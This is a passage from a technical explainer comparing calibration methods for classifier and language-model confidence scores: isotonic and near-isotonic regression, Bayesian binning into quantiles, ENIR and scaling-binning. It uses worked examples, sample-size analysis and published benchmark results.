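Smoothing can break the order that isotonic regression established. Suppose the lowest block has one wrong answer and the next block has one right answer out of ten. Their averages are 0 and 0.10, but the Laplace correction turns them into 0.33 and 0.17 because it changes the averages of small blocks more than those of large ones. Running PAV again on the smoothed values, with the imaginary answers counted in the weights, gives both blocks 0.20 and restores the order.

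Another response is to judge calibrators by a different loss. In *CalArena*, Berta and colleagues rank methods by the Brier score because a single answer can make the log loss infinite, while its squared error is at most 1.

The problem is smaller when many answers share the highest score. In Dai and Wang's study, Gemini often replied "100", and 79% of those answers were right. The top block would therefore have an output of at least 0.79, but below 1 because some of those answers were wrong.

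### Scores between and beyond the fitted points

The least-squares problem fixes the outputs only at the calibration scores. Between 0.91, where the output is 2/3, and 0.94, where it is 1, any values that don't decrease fit equally well. *Calibration Meets Reality* describes the solution as a right-continuous step function, which stays at 2/3 until the score reaches 0.94. The Python library scikit-learn instead draws a straight line between the two points, so a new score of 0.925 gets 0.83.

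The difference is negligible when thousands of distinct scores leave only tiny gaps. It matters more for verbalized confidence, where a model may often output 90 or 95 but rarely anything in between. Centred isotonic regression extends the straight lines so that they run from the middle of one block to the middle of the next.

For a score outside the range of the calibration set, scikit-learn's isotonic regression returns a missing value by default. The library's own calibration tool uses the option to clip, which returns the output for the nearest calibration score. With clipping, a new answer in the example with a score of 0.20 would get 0, because the nearest calibration score, 0.52, belongs to one wrong answer. Three equal-mass bins would give it 0.25, the average of four labels.

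### When accuracy falls as the score rises

Isotonic regression can't reproduce a real fall in accuracy as scores rise. Suppose the scores form three equal-sized groups, with accuracies of 60%, 80% and 70% from the lowest group to the highest. With enough labels, the outputs will be close to 0.60, 0.75 and 0.75. The map is still calibrated, because 0.75 is the accuracy of the top two groups combined, but it no longer distinguishes between them. If accuracy fell all the way from the lowest score to the highest, every answer would get the base rate.

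*Binary Classifier Calibration using an Ensemble of Near Isotonic Regression Models* (2015) tests such a case on simulated data with an oval boundary between two classes. A classifier limited to a straight boundary ranked the examples almost at random. Isotonic regression reduced the square root of its Brier score from 0.52 to 0.46, while an average of more flexible fits reduced it to 0.38. A classifier that could fit the oval ranked the examples almost perfectly, and isotonic regression then did as well as the flexible method.

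In the same experiment, isotonic regression reportedly raised the ECE of the straight-line classifier from 0.28 to 0.35. The wrong order alone doesn't explain this increase. Block averages match the labels on the fitting data whatever the true shape is, and with 1,000 fitting examples they should nearly match on new data too. A wrong order should mainly increase refinement loss, and the gap between 0.46 and 0.38 is better evidence of that effect.

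Near-isotonic regression relaxes the rule. It allows the outputs to fall but adds a penalty for each fall. Fu and Narasimhan, in *Near Isotonic and Near Convex Regression*, give the objective, which Tibshirani, Hoefling and Tibshirani published in 2011:

$$\min_{\beta}\ \frac12\sum_{i=1}^{n}(y_i-\beta_i)^2+\lambda\sum_{i=1}^{n-1}(\beta_i-\beta_{i+1})_+$$

Here $\beta_i$ is the output for the $i$-th answer, and $(x)_+$ equals $x$ if $x$ is positive and 0 otherwise, so increases from one output to the next add no penalty. The outputs equal the labels when $\lambda=0$ and the isotonic fit when $\lambda$ is large enough.

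A modified version of PAV finds the solutions for all values of $\lambda$ in one pass, in time proportional to $n\log n$. As $\lambda$ grows, the outputs on either side of a fall move towards each other at a constant rate. When they meet, their blocks merge, and they never separate again. On the twelve answers, the path looks like this:

| Score | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
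|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\lambda=0$ | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| $\lambda=1/2$ | 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| $\lambda=2/3$ | 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

With a penalty of 1/2, two falls remain, after 0.58 and after 0.87. With a penalty of 2/3, both are gone, and raising it further changes nothing. In the intermediate fit, outputs no longer match the labels exactly. For example, both answers with an output of 0.25 are wrong. The outputs at the ends are still exactly 0 and 1.

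As $\lambda$ increases, the penalty removes drops supported by few answers before drops of the same size supported by many. If two neighbouring blocks hold $m$ answers each and the average drops by $d$ from one to the next, with no other drops beside them, they merge at $\lambda=dm/2$. A drop from 1 to 0 between two single answers disappears at $\lambda=1/2$, while a drop of 0.1 between two blocks of 200 answers lasts until $\lambda=10$. A value of $\lambda$ between these two can smooth out the noise of single labels and keep a drop that many answers support.

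One can choose $\lambda$ by cross-validation, which tests each fit on held-out answers. R-bloggers' *What is nearly-isotonic regression?* suggests also using it to check the order assumption. If the isotonic end of the path predicts held-out labels about as well as the best value of $\lambda$, the assumption is reasonable and ordinary isotonic regression is enough.

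## What does Bayesian averaging over binnings add?

Histogram binning fitted to the twelve answers maps a new score of 0.80 to 0.33 with two bins and to 0.75 with three. Bayesian binning into quantiles (BBQ) fits many histograms, each with a different number of equal-mass bins, and averages their outputs, so the user doesn't have to choose one number of bins. A histogram's weight in the average depends on how probable it makes the correctness labels in the calibration set.

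### How BBQ scores a binning

*Obtaining Well Calibrated Probabilities Using Bayesian Binning* (Naeini, Cooper and Hauskrecht, 2015) scores each binning $M$ by $P(M)\,P(D\mid M)$, where $D$ is the calibration set. It uses the same prior $P(M)$ for every binning, so the weights depend only on the marginal likelihood $P(D\mid M)$.

The marginal likelihood is the probability of the observed labels if nobody knows the true accuracy in each bin. It averages over all the values that the accuracy could have, using a Beta distribution as the prior. A Beta distribution has two parameters, $\alpha$ and $\beta$, which act like counts of imaginary right and wrong answers. If bin $b$ of $B$ holds $r_b$ right and $w_b$ wrong answers, $n_b$ in total, then

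$$P(D\mid M)=\prod_{b=1}^{B}\frac{\Gamma(N'/B)}{\Gamma(n_b+N'/B)}\cdot\frac{\Gamma(r_b+\alpha_b)}{\Gamma(\alpha_b)}\cdot\frac{\Gamma(w_b+\beta_b)}{\Gamma(\beta_b)}.$$

The gamma function $\Gamma$ extends the factorial to fractions, with $\Gamma(k+1)=k!$ for whole numbers. The parameters of the prior are

$$\alpha_b=\frac{N'}{B}\,p_b,\qquad \beta_b=\frac{N'}{B}\,(1-p_b),\qquad N'=2,$$

where $p_b$ is the midpoint of the bin. All the bins together therefore share two imaginary answers. With ten bins, each gets 0.2 of an answer, and for a bin from 0.9 to 1, 0.19 of that counts as right. The prior pulls each bin's output towards the raw score, but so weakly that a few labels outweigh it.

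The calibrated probability for a score $s$ is the weighted average over the $T$ binnings:

$$g(s)=\sum_{i=1}^{T}\frac{\text{Score}(M_i)}{\sum_{j}\text{Score}(M_j)}\;g_i(s).$$

Each $g_i$ is an ordinary histogram, except that it adds the imaginary answers to the counts, so its output in bin $b$ is $(r_b+\alpha_b)/(n_b+N'/B)$.

For a calibration set of $N$ answers, the number of bins ranges from $\sqrt[3]{N}/10$ to $10\sqrt[3]{N}$, or from 1 to 100 bins for 1,000 answers. Naeini and colleagues chose this range because earlier theory had shown that, under certain smoothness conditions, histogram classifiers learn at the best possible rate when the number of bins grows like $\sqrt[3]{N}$. The theory covers equal-width bins, and they conjectured but did not prove that it also holds for equal-mass bins.

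The method also has an optional step that drops low-scoring binnings. It sorts the binnings from highest to lowest score and drops all those after the first one whose score exceeds the next by at most 0.001 times the variance of the scores.

BBQ simplifies a method from *Binary Classifier Calibration* (Naeini, Cooper and Hauskrecht, 2014), which averages over every possible way of cutting the sorted scores into bins. For $N$ answers there are $2^{N-1}$ ways, which is 2,048 for twelve answers and far too many to enumerate for 1,000. Dynamic programming reduces the work to about $N^2$ steps, but each new prediction needs that many again unless the results are stored on a grid. BBQ considers only equal-mass bins, although *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) describes it as averaging over all possible binnings, as the 2014 method does. The restriction seems to lose little. Naeini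 and Cooper (2017), in *Binary classifier calibration using an ensemble of piecewise linear regression models*, report that the two methods performed similarly on small data sets.

### The twelve answers with one to four bins

The calculation is easier by hand with the prior from the 2014 paper, which sets $\alpha=\beta=1$ in every bin. Before any labels come in, every accuracy from 0 to 1 is then equally likely. The factor for each bin becomes

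$$\frac{r_b!\,w_b!}{(n_b+1)!},$$

and the bin's output is $(r_b+1)/(n_b+2)$, which is the Laplace correction.

Predicting the labels in a bin one at a time and multiplying their probabilities gives the same factor. The last three of the twelve answers, for example, are all correct. The predicted probability of a correct answer is 1/2 for the first, since nothing is known yet, 2/3 for the second and 3/4 for the third. The product is 1/4, which matches the formula's $3!\,0!/4!$. The predictions start again from 1/2 in every additional bin, so splitting a bin raises the score only if the labels on the two sides differ enough to make up for the restart.

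| Bins | Outputs, from lowest scores to highest | Marginal likelihood | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.57 | 1/10,296 | 0.16 |
| 2 | 0.38, 0.75 | 1/4,410 | 0.38 |
| 3 | 0.33, 0.67, 0.67 | 1/8,000 | 0.21 |
| 4 | 0.40, 0.40, 0.60, 0.80 | 1/6,912 | 0.24 |

A score of 0.99 falls in the top bin of every histogram, so its calibrated probability is

$$0.16\times0.57+0.38\times0.75+0.21\times0.67+0.24\times0.80\approx0.72.$$

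The same calculation gives 0.40 for scores up to about 0.71, then 0.47, 0.67 and 0.72 as the score rises. Isotonic regression mapped 0.99 to exactly 1. BBQ's estimates are less extreme, partly because of the imaginary answers and partly because the histograms with fewer bins pull the output towards the base rate.

With so few labels, the weights depend on the prior. Under the prior from the 2015 paper, they become 0.44, 0.41, 0.03 and 0.11, and the output for a confidence of 0.99 becomes 0.74. The three-bin binning loses most of its weight because its top bin contains the wrong answer at 0.91, which is improbable under a prior that puts the accuracy there near 0.95.

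Stopping at four bins matters too. Under the simpler prior, twelve bins with one answer each would give every label a probability of 1/2. Their marginal likelihood is 1/4,096, slightly higher than that of two bins. Treating each label as a coin flip therefore explains these twelve labels about as well as any of the histograms in the table.

### What averaging changes

The averaged map depends much less on any single bin count. It maps the score of 0.80 to 0.47, whereas two bins mapped it to 0.33 and three bins to 0.75. The steps are also smaller, because the histograms have their edges in different places. At 0.805, the two-bin histogram in the table jumps from 0.38 to 0.75, while the average goes from 0.47 to 0.67.

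The average of several histograms is still a step function, with a possible step wherever any of them has one. *A nonparametric Bayesian method of translating machine learning scores to probabilities* accepts that BBQ is accurate overall but argues that its outputs could be finer-grained and cover a wider range.

Like plain histogram binning, BBQ doesn't require a higher score to get a higher output. The averaged map happens to rise across the twelve answers, but it can dip if the histograms with the most weight dip. BBQ therefore doesn't use the fact that most models' scores rank answers fairly well.

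With more labels, the averaging often disappears. If the calibration set held a hundred copies of each of the twelve answers, the four-bin histogram would get practically all the weight among the four candidates. *Federated Calibration and Evaluation of Binary Classifiers* (2022) reports a similar case where all the weight went to one histogram, so BBQ amounted to choosing the number of bins. This is still useful because the choice comes from the data, but the steps between bins are as abrupt as in any other histogram.

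When labels are few, averaging can make more difference, but the weights are based on less evidence. In the leave-one-out test used for the other methods, with the weights recomputed each time, averaging histograms with one to four bins gives a Brier score of 0.281, and using only the highest-scoring histogram each time gives 0.280. Both are worse than the 0.240 of the raw scores, so twelve labels are too few for BBQ as well.

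BBQ needs only the counts of right and wrong answers in each bin, so several organisations can fit a shared calibrator without exchanging individual answers. *Private Federated Multiclass Post-hoc Calibration* (2025) does this by adding up counts from fine bins and merging the bins to get histograms with 2, 4, 8 and more bins. If the parties add noise to their counts for privacy, the noise can distort the weights given to the histograms. In the 2022 experiments, it tended to shift weight towards histograms with more bins when a coarse histogram would have been safer.

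### The original experiments

Naeini and colleagues first tested BBQ on simulated data with an oval boundary between two classes, the kind of data that showed the limits of isotonic regression. They used 1,000 examples for training and calibration and 1,000 for testing. The classifier was a linear support vector machine, which separates classes with a straight line.

| Straight-line classifier | Uncorrected | Platt scaling | Isotonic regression | Histogram binning | BBQ |
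|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Area under the ROC curve | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| Square root of the Brier score | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.38 |
| ECE | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.07 | 0.03 |

Most of the improvement comes from letting the calibration map fall as well as rise, which plain histogram binning already does. Averaging over binnings lowers the ECE from 0.07 to 0.03 but barely changes the Brier score. When the classifier could learn a curved decision boundary, BBQ and isotonic regression did equally well.

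The second test used 30 public data sets and three types of classifier: logistic regression, support vector machines and naive Bayes. For each data set, Naeini and colleagues ranked the uncorrected classifier and the four calibration methods from best to worst, then tested whether the average ranks differed by more than chance would explain. BBQ had a significantly lower ECE than every other method with all three classifiers. It also had a significantly lower worst-bin error. On the Brier score, it beat Platt scaling and histogram binning but not isotonic regression.

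The advantage on ECE is weaker evidence than it looks, because ECE does not measure refinement. A decade later, Berta and colleagues found a more extreme version of the same pattern in their *CalArena* benchmark. On three two-class benchmarks, BBQ ranked second, second and first out of 20 entries on ECE, but 15th, 15th and 17th on the Brier score.

That result may not be entirely fair to the published method. Berta and colleagues used the version in netcal, a Python library that, according to its documentation, does not support the original scoring formula. It uses simpler approximations and, by default, equal-width bins. *BayesianBinningQuantiles* in pycalib has the equal-mass bins and Beta prior of the 2015 method.

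### Averaging near-isotonic fits

Naeini and Cooper, who had both worked on BBQ, later proposed a successor that makes some use of the ranking, called an ensemble of near-isotonic regressions (ENIR). It averages near-isotonic fits for different values of the penalty $\lambda$, so the user doesn't have to choose a value.

The candidates are the fits at the values of $\lambda$ where blocks merge. The last of them is the ordinary isotonic fit. ENIR leaves out the fit at $\lambda=0$, which simply copies the labels. It weights the others by the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), a common approximation to the marginal likelihood:

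$$\text{BIC}=-2\ln L+K\ln N,\qquad \text{weight}\propto e^{-\text{BIC}/2},$$

where $L$ is the probability of the labels under the fit and $K$ is its number of blocks.

On the twelve answers, blocks merge at $\lambda=1/2$ and $\lambda=2/3$, so there are two candidates. The first has seven blocks, a BIC of 25.2 and a weight of 0.23. The second is the isotonic fit, with five blocks, a BIC of 22.8 and a weight of 0.77. The average keeps a small dip, from 0.69 at a score of 0.87 to 0.63 at 0.91, while isotonic regression gives 0.67 at both scores. The average still maps a score of 0.99 to exactly 1, because both candidates do and this calculation adds no imaginary answers.

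Naeini and Cooper compared the three methods on 40 data sets ranging from 42 to 581,012 examples. The table gives the average ranks, where 1 is best and 3 is worst.

| Classifier | Measure | Isotonic regression | BBQ | ENIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Brier score | 1.93 | 2.63 | 1.45 |
| Logistic regression | ECE | 2.13 | 1.98 | 1.90 |
| Support vector machine | Brier score | 1.85 | 2.48 | 1.68 |
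| Support vector machine | ECE | 2.08 | 2.03 | 1.90 |
| Naive Bayes | Brier score | 2.20 | 2.38 | 1.43 |
| Naive Bayes | ECE | 2.48 | 2.08 | 1.45 |

On the Brier score, ENIR significantly beat BBQ with all three classifiers and beat isotonic regression with two. On ECE, its lead was significant only for naive Bayes. BBQ had the worst average Brier rank with every classifier, behind even isotonic regression, which suggests that using the order of the scores helped more on these data than averaging over bin counts. However, ranks don't show how large the differences were, and the calibrators were trained on the same examples as the classifiers, which is riskier than using a separate calibration set.

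Because ENIR's output is still a step function, Naeini and Cooper also describe ELiTE, which averages fits made of connected straight lines so that nearby scores no longer have to share a value.

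## How does scaling-binning combine a fitted curve with bins?

Scaling-binning fits a parametric curve to the calibration set, sorts the curve's outputs into equal-mass bins, and gives every answer the average output in its bin. Like histogram binning, it produces only a few distinct values, but the correctness labels affect those values only through the fitted curve.

Kumar and colleagues proposed scaling-binning in 2019. They wanted a calibrator that needs as few labels as Platt scaling but has a finite set of outputs, because nobody can reliably measure calibration error when the outputs vary continuously.

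### The three steps

Kumar and colleagues split the calibration set into three parts, $T_1$, $T_2$ and $T_3$.

1. **Fit a curve.** From a family of curves such as Platt scaling, choose the curve $g$ that minimises the squared error $\sum(y_i-g(s_i))^2$ on $T_1$.
2. **Place the bins.** Compute $g(s_i)$ for the answers in $T_2$, and set the edges so that each of the $B$ bins holds the same number of these fitted values.
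3. **Average.** In each bin, average the fitted values of the answers from $T_3$ that land there.

A new answer with score $s$ gets the average for the bin that contains $g(s)$. If $R_j$ is the set of answers from $T_3$ in bin $j$, the output for that bin is

$$\hat\mu_j=\frac{1}{|R_j|}\sum_{i\in R_j}g(s_i).$$

Histogram binning uses the labels $y_i$ where scaling-binning uses the fitted values $g(s_i)$. The binning step in scaling-binning treats these fitted values as if they were the labels, and Manggala and colleagues describe them as a "proxy ground truth".

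Steps 2 and 3 don't use labels, so $T_2$ and $T_3$ can consist of unmarked answers, and all the marked answers can be used to fit the curve. This matters for language models because marking thousands of answers takes much more work than generating and scoring them.

If the curve rises with the score, the bin averages do too, so the method can't rank a higher-scoring answer below a lower-scoring one. A sigmoid curve stays strictly between 0 and 1, and so do its bin averages.

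### The twelve answers with a fitted line

A straight line keeps the arithmetic short. The least-squares line through the twelve answers is

$$g(s)=1.496\,s-0.595.$$

With three bins of four answers, the two kinds of average come out as follows.

| Scores | Labels | Fitted values | Mean label (histogram binning) | Mean fitted value (scaling-binning) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.52 to 0.69 | 0, 1, 0, 0 | 0.18, 0.27, 0.35, 0.44 | 0.25 | 0.31 |
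| 0.74 to 0.87 | 1, 0, 1, 1 | 0.51, 0.57, 0.65, 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.61 |
| 0.91 to 0.99 | 0, 1, 1, 1 | 0.77, 0.81, 0.86, 0.89 | 0.75 | 0.83 |

Histogram binning gives the top two bins the same output because each contains one wrong answer. The line gives them different outputs because it follows the trend across all twelve answers.

This example uses the same twelve answers for all three steps. A split into three parts would leave four labels for fitting the line.

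A line is also slightly unsuitable, because it gives negative probabilities for scores below 0.40. Binning hides the problem here, since a new answer with a score of 0.20 has a fitted value of about −0.30 but falls into the lowest bin and gets 0.31. The Platt curve fitted earlier stays between 0 and 1, and averaging its outputs in the same three bins gives 0.32, 0.56 and 0.87.

On the answers used for fitting, the binned line has a Brier score of 0.197, slightly worse than the 0.188 of three-bin histogram binning. The binned line does better in the leave-one-out test, where the line is refitted without each answer in turn and its values are averaged over the other three answers in the bin. Its Brier score is then 0.280, compared with 0.333 for the histogram. The raw scores have a lower Brier score than either, at 0.240.

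### Why averaging fitted values is less noisy

Labels are either 0 or 1, so they vary a lot even inside a narrow bin. The four labels in the top bin have a standard deviation of 0.43. The four fitted values there range only from 0.77 to 0.89 and have a standard deviation of 0.05. The standard error is therefore about 0.22 for an average of four such labels and about 0.02 for an average of four such fitted values.

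That comparison makes scaling-binning look better than it is, because the fitted line comes from noisy labels and could be in the wrong place. If the answer at 0.91 had been right, scaling-binning's top output would have risen from 0.83 to 0.99. The histogram's top output would have risen from 0.75 to 1, which isn't much worse.

The main advantage of scaling-binning over histogram binning is that it estimates fewer numbers from the labels. If a label has noise variance $\sigma^2$, a least-squares fit with $k$ free numbers and $n$ labels has an average squared error from noise of about $k\sigma^2/n$. Histogram binning fits one number per bin, so $k=B$. A line has $k=2$, however many bins are applied afterward. The advantage is small with three bins, but with 100 bins, 1,000 labels and $\sigma^2=0.2$, the typical error from noise (the square root of the average squared error) is about 0.14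 for the histogram and 0.02 for the line.

### A different method under the same name

Some later descriptions leave out the change from labels to fitted values. In the text of their *CalArena* benchmark, Berta and colleagues write scaling-binning as $\text{Hist}(\text{PS}(p))$, or histogram binning applied to Platt-scaled scores. *MBCT* (2022), a paper on tree-based binning, describes it more loosely as a combination of Platt scaling and histogram binning.

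The outputs of equal-mass bins depend only on the order of the scores, so with these bins the method in the *CalArena* formula would give the same outputs as plain histogram binning. On the twelve answers, they would again be 0.25, 0.75 and 0.75. With equal-width bins, scaling first can change the outputs because it moves scores across the fixed edges.

The benchmark's results probably describe the original method. Berta and colleagues report using the `uncertainty-calibration` package. Kumar and colleagues wrote this package, and its listing on PyPI, the Python package index, includes a calibrator called `PlattBinnerCalibrator`. The results also support this. On the largest two-class benchmark, equal-mass histogram binning worsened log loss by 0.125 on average, whereas scaling-binning improved it by 0.0065. The gap makes sense if only the histogram could output exactly 0 or 1.

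### The theorem and its sample sizes

Kumar and colleagues measure calibration error by its root mean square,

$$\text{CE}(g)=\sqrt{E\bigl[(g(S)-P(Y=1\mid g(S)))^2\bigr]},$$

so $\text{CE}^2$ is the calibration loss from the split of the Brier score. Their main theorem covers a family of curves $\mathcal G$ under these assumptions:

- Each curve has a finite number of parameters and outputs between 0 and 1.
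- Each curve is injective, meaning that it never gives two different scores the same value.
- With unlimited data, the fitted parameters converge to a single best choice.
- The curves and their squared error are smooth enough in the parameters for standard large-sample theory to apply.

For any failure probability $\delta$, there is then a constant $c$ such that, if

$$n\ge c\left(B\log B+\frac{\log B}{\epsilon^2}\right),$$

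the calibrator satisfies, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\text{CE}(\hat g_B)^2\le 2\,\text{CE}(g^*)^2+\epsilon^2.$$

Here $g^*$ is the best-calibrated curve in the family. The result is nearly as well calibrated as $g^*$, up to a factor of 2 in the squared error and a margin $\epsilon$ that shrinks with more data. Ignoring logarithms, the number of answers needed grows like $B+1/\epsilon^2$ for scaling-binning and $B/\epsilon^2$ for histogram binning. With $\epsilon=0.05$, these expressions are 410 and 4,000 for ten bins, and 500 and 40,000 for 100 bins. Both expressions leave out unknown constants, so these figures show only how the requirements grow.

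The proof follows the three steps of the algorithm. After fitting, the curve's squared calibration error exceeds the lowest in the family by at most a constant multiple of $1/n$. This step requires injective curves, which all have the same refinement loss, so their Brier scores differ only because of calibration. Placing the bin edges takes about $B\log B$ answers, enough to ensure that each bin's true share of answers is between half and double the intended $1/B$.

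In the averaging step, a bin has about $n/B$ fitted values. If the bin has width $w_j$, their average has a squared error of at most about $w_j^2B/n$. Weighting each bin by its share $1/B$ and adding up gives

$$\sum_{j=1}^{B}\frac1B\cdot\frac{w_j^2B}{n}=\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^{B}w_j^2\le\frac1n,$$

because the widths are at most 1 and add up to 1. The number of bins cancels. Labels in every bin range over the full distance from 0 to 1, so the same sum with $w_j=1$ gives $B/n$, which is where histogram binning's extra factor of $B$ comes from.

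The theorem gives no value for $c$, so readers can't use it to work out how many answers to mark. Kumar and colleagues list a version with explicit constants as future work.

### When the curve has the wrong shape

More labels don't fix a badly chosen family. If the calibration set held a hundred copies of each of the twelve answers, the least-squares line would be the same, and so would the outputs of 0.31, 0.61 and 0.83. Histogram binning would still output 0.25, 0.75 and 0.75, each now estimated from 400 labels. If those are the true accuracies, the line leaves a calibration error of 0.10, mostly because the middle bin is too low by 0.14. The term $2\,\text{CE}(g^*)^2$ in the theorem covers this kind of error, and it doesn't shrink as $n$ grows.

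The noise formula gives a rough idea of when histogram binning overtakes a two-parameter curve. If $b$ is the error that remains after binning the best curve, the histogram wins once

$$n>\frac{(B-2)\,\sigma^2}{b^2}.$$

For ten bins and $\sigma^2=0.2$, this happens at 640 labels if $b=0.05$ and at 4,000 if $b=0.02$. A slightly wrong curve can therefore be the better choice even when the calibration set is quite large.

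Manggala and colleagues adapt the method to calibrate groups of questions separately. Their bound on the error in each bin accounts for the same problem with a term $\nu$, the largest gap between the average fitted value and the true accuracy at any score. To guarantee an error of at most 0.15, they need about 250 answers per bin when $\nu=0$ and more than 1,000 when $\nu=0.1$. Gupta and Ramdas point out that, for some data distributions, every injective curve is badly calibrated, which makes the theorem's bound useless for those distributions.

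Binning removes errors that cancel in a bin's average, which happens when the curve is too high for some answers in the bin and too low for others. Kumar and colleagues simulated this with a true accuracy that lay randomly 0.02 above or below a sigmoid curve. With 3,000 answers and ten bins, the squared calibration error was about a fifth of that for the fitted sigmoid alone. It fell because binning gives every answer in a bin the same probability, and calibration error doesn't count differences in accuracy among answers with the same probability. The binned map still doesn't identify which answers lie above the curve. Binning also doesn't remove an error that has the same sign across a whole bin, such as the 0.14 above.

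### The image experiments

In 2019, Kumar and colleagues tested the method on image classifiers. In every experiment, they used a sigmoid as the curve and calibrated with 1,000 labelled images drawn at random with replacement.

The main test used CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and a VGG16 neural network that classified 93.1% of them correctly. The researchers calibrated the probability of each class separately, measured the error on all 10,000 validation images, and repeated the procedure 100 times. With 100 bins per class, scaling-binning had a 35% lower calibration error than histogram binning. When they required a calibration error of at most 0.02, scaling-binning also had a 9% lower Brier score, because it could use more bins without exceeding the limit.

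A second test is closer to language model confidence, because the score was the network's probability for its top prediction and the label recorded whether that prediction was right. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, another VGG16 network was right 64.3% of the time. Scaling-binning and histogram binning did about equally well with one or five bins. Scaling-binning was better from ten bins upwards, and with 100 bins its calibration error was nearly five times lower. On CIFAR-10, scaling-binning was better only with more than about 30 bins, and histogram binning was better with few bins. Kumar and colleagues suggest that the CIFAR-10 network's 93% accuracy left little to correct, and they advise trying both methods.

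With 100 bins and 1,000 labels, histogram binning has only ten labels per bin, so the largest gaps come from a setting that suits it badly. The test images also included the calibration images. Kumar and colleagues treated the validation images as the whole population after finding that results from a separate test set depended heavily on which 1,000 images they drew for calibration. They also used the same data for all three steps because this worked better in practice, although their proof requires splitting the data into separate parts.

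Simulations with a correctly specified curve matched the theory closely. Doubling the number of answers from 1,000 to 2,000 halved the squared calibration error of both histogram binning and scaling-binning. With 2,000 answers, increasing the number of bins from 5 to 20 multiplied histogram binning's squared error by 3.7 but barely changed scaling-binning's.

These comparisons were mostly with histogram binning. *CalArena*, by Berta and colleagues, also compares scaling-binning with its own first step, Platt scaling on the log-odds. The table gives ranks among 20 entries on the three two-class benchmarks.

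| Benchmark | Scaling-binning, ECE | Scaling-binning, Brier score | Platt scaling, Brier score | Uncorrected scores, Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical models on tabular data | 3 | 19 | 6 | 18 |
| Newer models on tabular data | 1 | 19 | 2 | 17 |
| Image classifiers | 7 | 10 | 2 | 20 |

On both tabular benchmarks, scaling-binning had a worse Brier score than no correction at all, despite its excellent ECE. Only equal-mass histogram binning ranked lower. Platt scaling ranked well ahead of scaling-binning on all three benchmarks, so on these data the binning step worsened refinement more than it improved calibration.

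## How many labelled answers do these methods need?

Temperature and Platt scaling can work with a few dozen labelled answers. Histogram binning and isotonic regression may start to help at 40 to 80, but they often need several hundred, and sometimes more than 1,000, to do as well as temperature or Platt scaling when the curve those methods fit has the right shape. Large errors in the raw scores take fewer labels to correct than small ones.

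### Noise in a single bin

A bin's output is the average of its $b$ correctness labels. If the true accuracy in the bin is $p$, the standard error of that average is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{b}}.$$

| True accuracy | 10 labels | 50 labels | 200 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.16 | 0.07 | 0.035 |
| 0.80 | 0.13 | 0.06 | 0.028 |
| 0.95 | 0.07 | 0.03 | 0.015 |

Ten labels in a bin are very few. If the bin's true accuracy is 0.8, all ten answers will be right about one time in ten, and the bin will then output a confidence of exactly 1. Halving the standard error of the bin's estimate takes four times as many labels.

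Whether this noise matters depends on the error it replaces. Suppose the raw scores in a bin are all too high by $d$. Their squared error is $d^2$, and the squared error of the bin's average is $p(1-p)/b$ on average, so binning helps once

$$b>\frac{p(1-p)}{d^2}.$$

At an accuracy of 0.8, this takes more than 4 labels if the scores are off by 0.2, more than 16 if they are off by 0.1, and more than 400 if they are off by 0.02. With a small calibration set, binning therefore tends to make a nearly calibrated model worse.

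### The best number of bins

A simple model shows how many bins best balance this noise against the detail lost in wide bins. Suppose $n$ calibration scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and accuracy rises linearly with the score, with slope $L$. Let $v$ be the variance of a single label.

With $B$ bins, each bin has $n/B$ labels, so noise adds $Bv/n$ to the expected squared error. Each bin is $1/B$ wide, so accuracy varies over a range of $L/B$ inside it. Values spread evenly over a range $r$ have a variance of $r^2/12$, so giving them all the same output adds $L^2/(12B^2)$. The total is

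$$\frac{Bv}{n}+\frac{L^2}{12B^2}.$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $B$ to zero gives $v/n=L^2/(6B^3)$, and therefore

$$B^*=\left(\frac{nL^2}{6v}\right)^{1/3}.$$

The table uses $L=1$ and $v=0.2$, the variance of a label when accuracy is about 0.72. The last two columns give the root-mean-square error. The curve in the last column has two fitted parameters and exactly the right shape, so its error comes only from noise and equals $\sqrt{2v/n}$.

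| Labels | Best number of bins | Labels per bin | Error of the histogram | Error of the curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4 | 25 | 0.115 | 0.063 |
| 1,000 | 9 | 111 | 0.053 | 0.020 |
| 10,000 | 20 | 500 | 0.025 | 0.006 |

With ten times as many labels, the best number of bins roughly doubles and the histogram's error roughly halves. The usual default of ten bins suits about 1,200 labels. For the twelve answers, the formula gives two bins, which also did best in the leave-one-out test.

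Nobody knows $L$ and $v$ exactly in advance, but a rough guess is good enough. With 1,000 labels, using 5 or 20 bins instead of 9 raises the error only from 0.053 to about 0.065. Using 100 bins raises it to 0.14.

Language model scores are rarely spread evenly, but the same formula works with equal-mass bins if $L$ measures how much accuracy rises from the lowest-ranked answer to the highest. If accuracy rises steadily from 0.60 to 0.95, then $L=0.35$ and $v\approx0.16$, and the best number of bins for 1,000 labels is five. Fewer bins are better when the scores separate right from wrong answers poorly.

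In *Minimum-Risk Recalibration of Classifiers*, Sun, Song and Hero (2023) proved an upper bound of the same form for equal-mass bins. Up to logarithmic factors, the bound scales as $B/n+1/B^2$, so the best $B$ again grows like $n^{1/3}$. Their proof assumes that accuracy never falls as the score rises and doesn't jump between neighbouring ranks. In their simulations, the noise term scaled as $B^{0.93}/n^{0.97}$ and the coarseness term as $1/B^{1.75}$, close to the theory. The total error changed little around its minimum.

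### How many blocks isotonic regression makes

Isotonic regression determines its blocks from the data. *An analysis of binary isotonic regression* (Rossellini, Barber and colleagues, 2026) cites two older results on how many blocks it makes from $n$ labels. The expected number grows no faster than $n^{1/3}$ if the data follow a rising trend with Gaussian noise of constant size, and no faster than $\log n$ if there is no trend.

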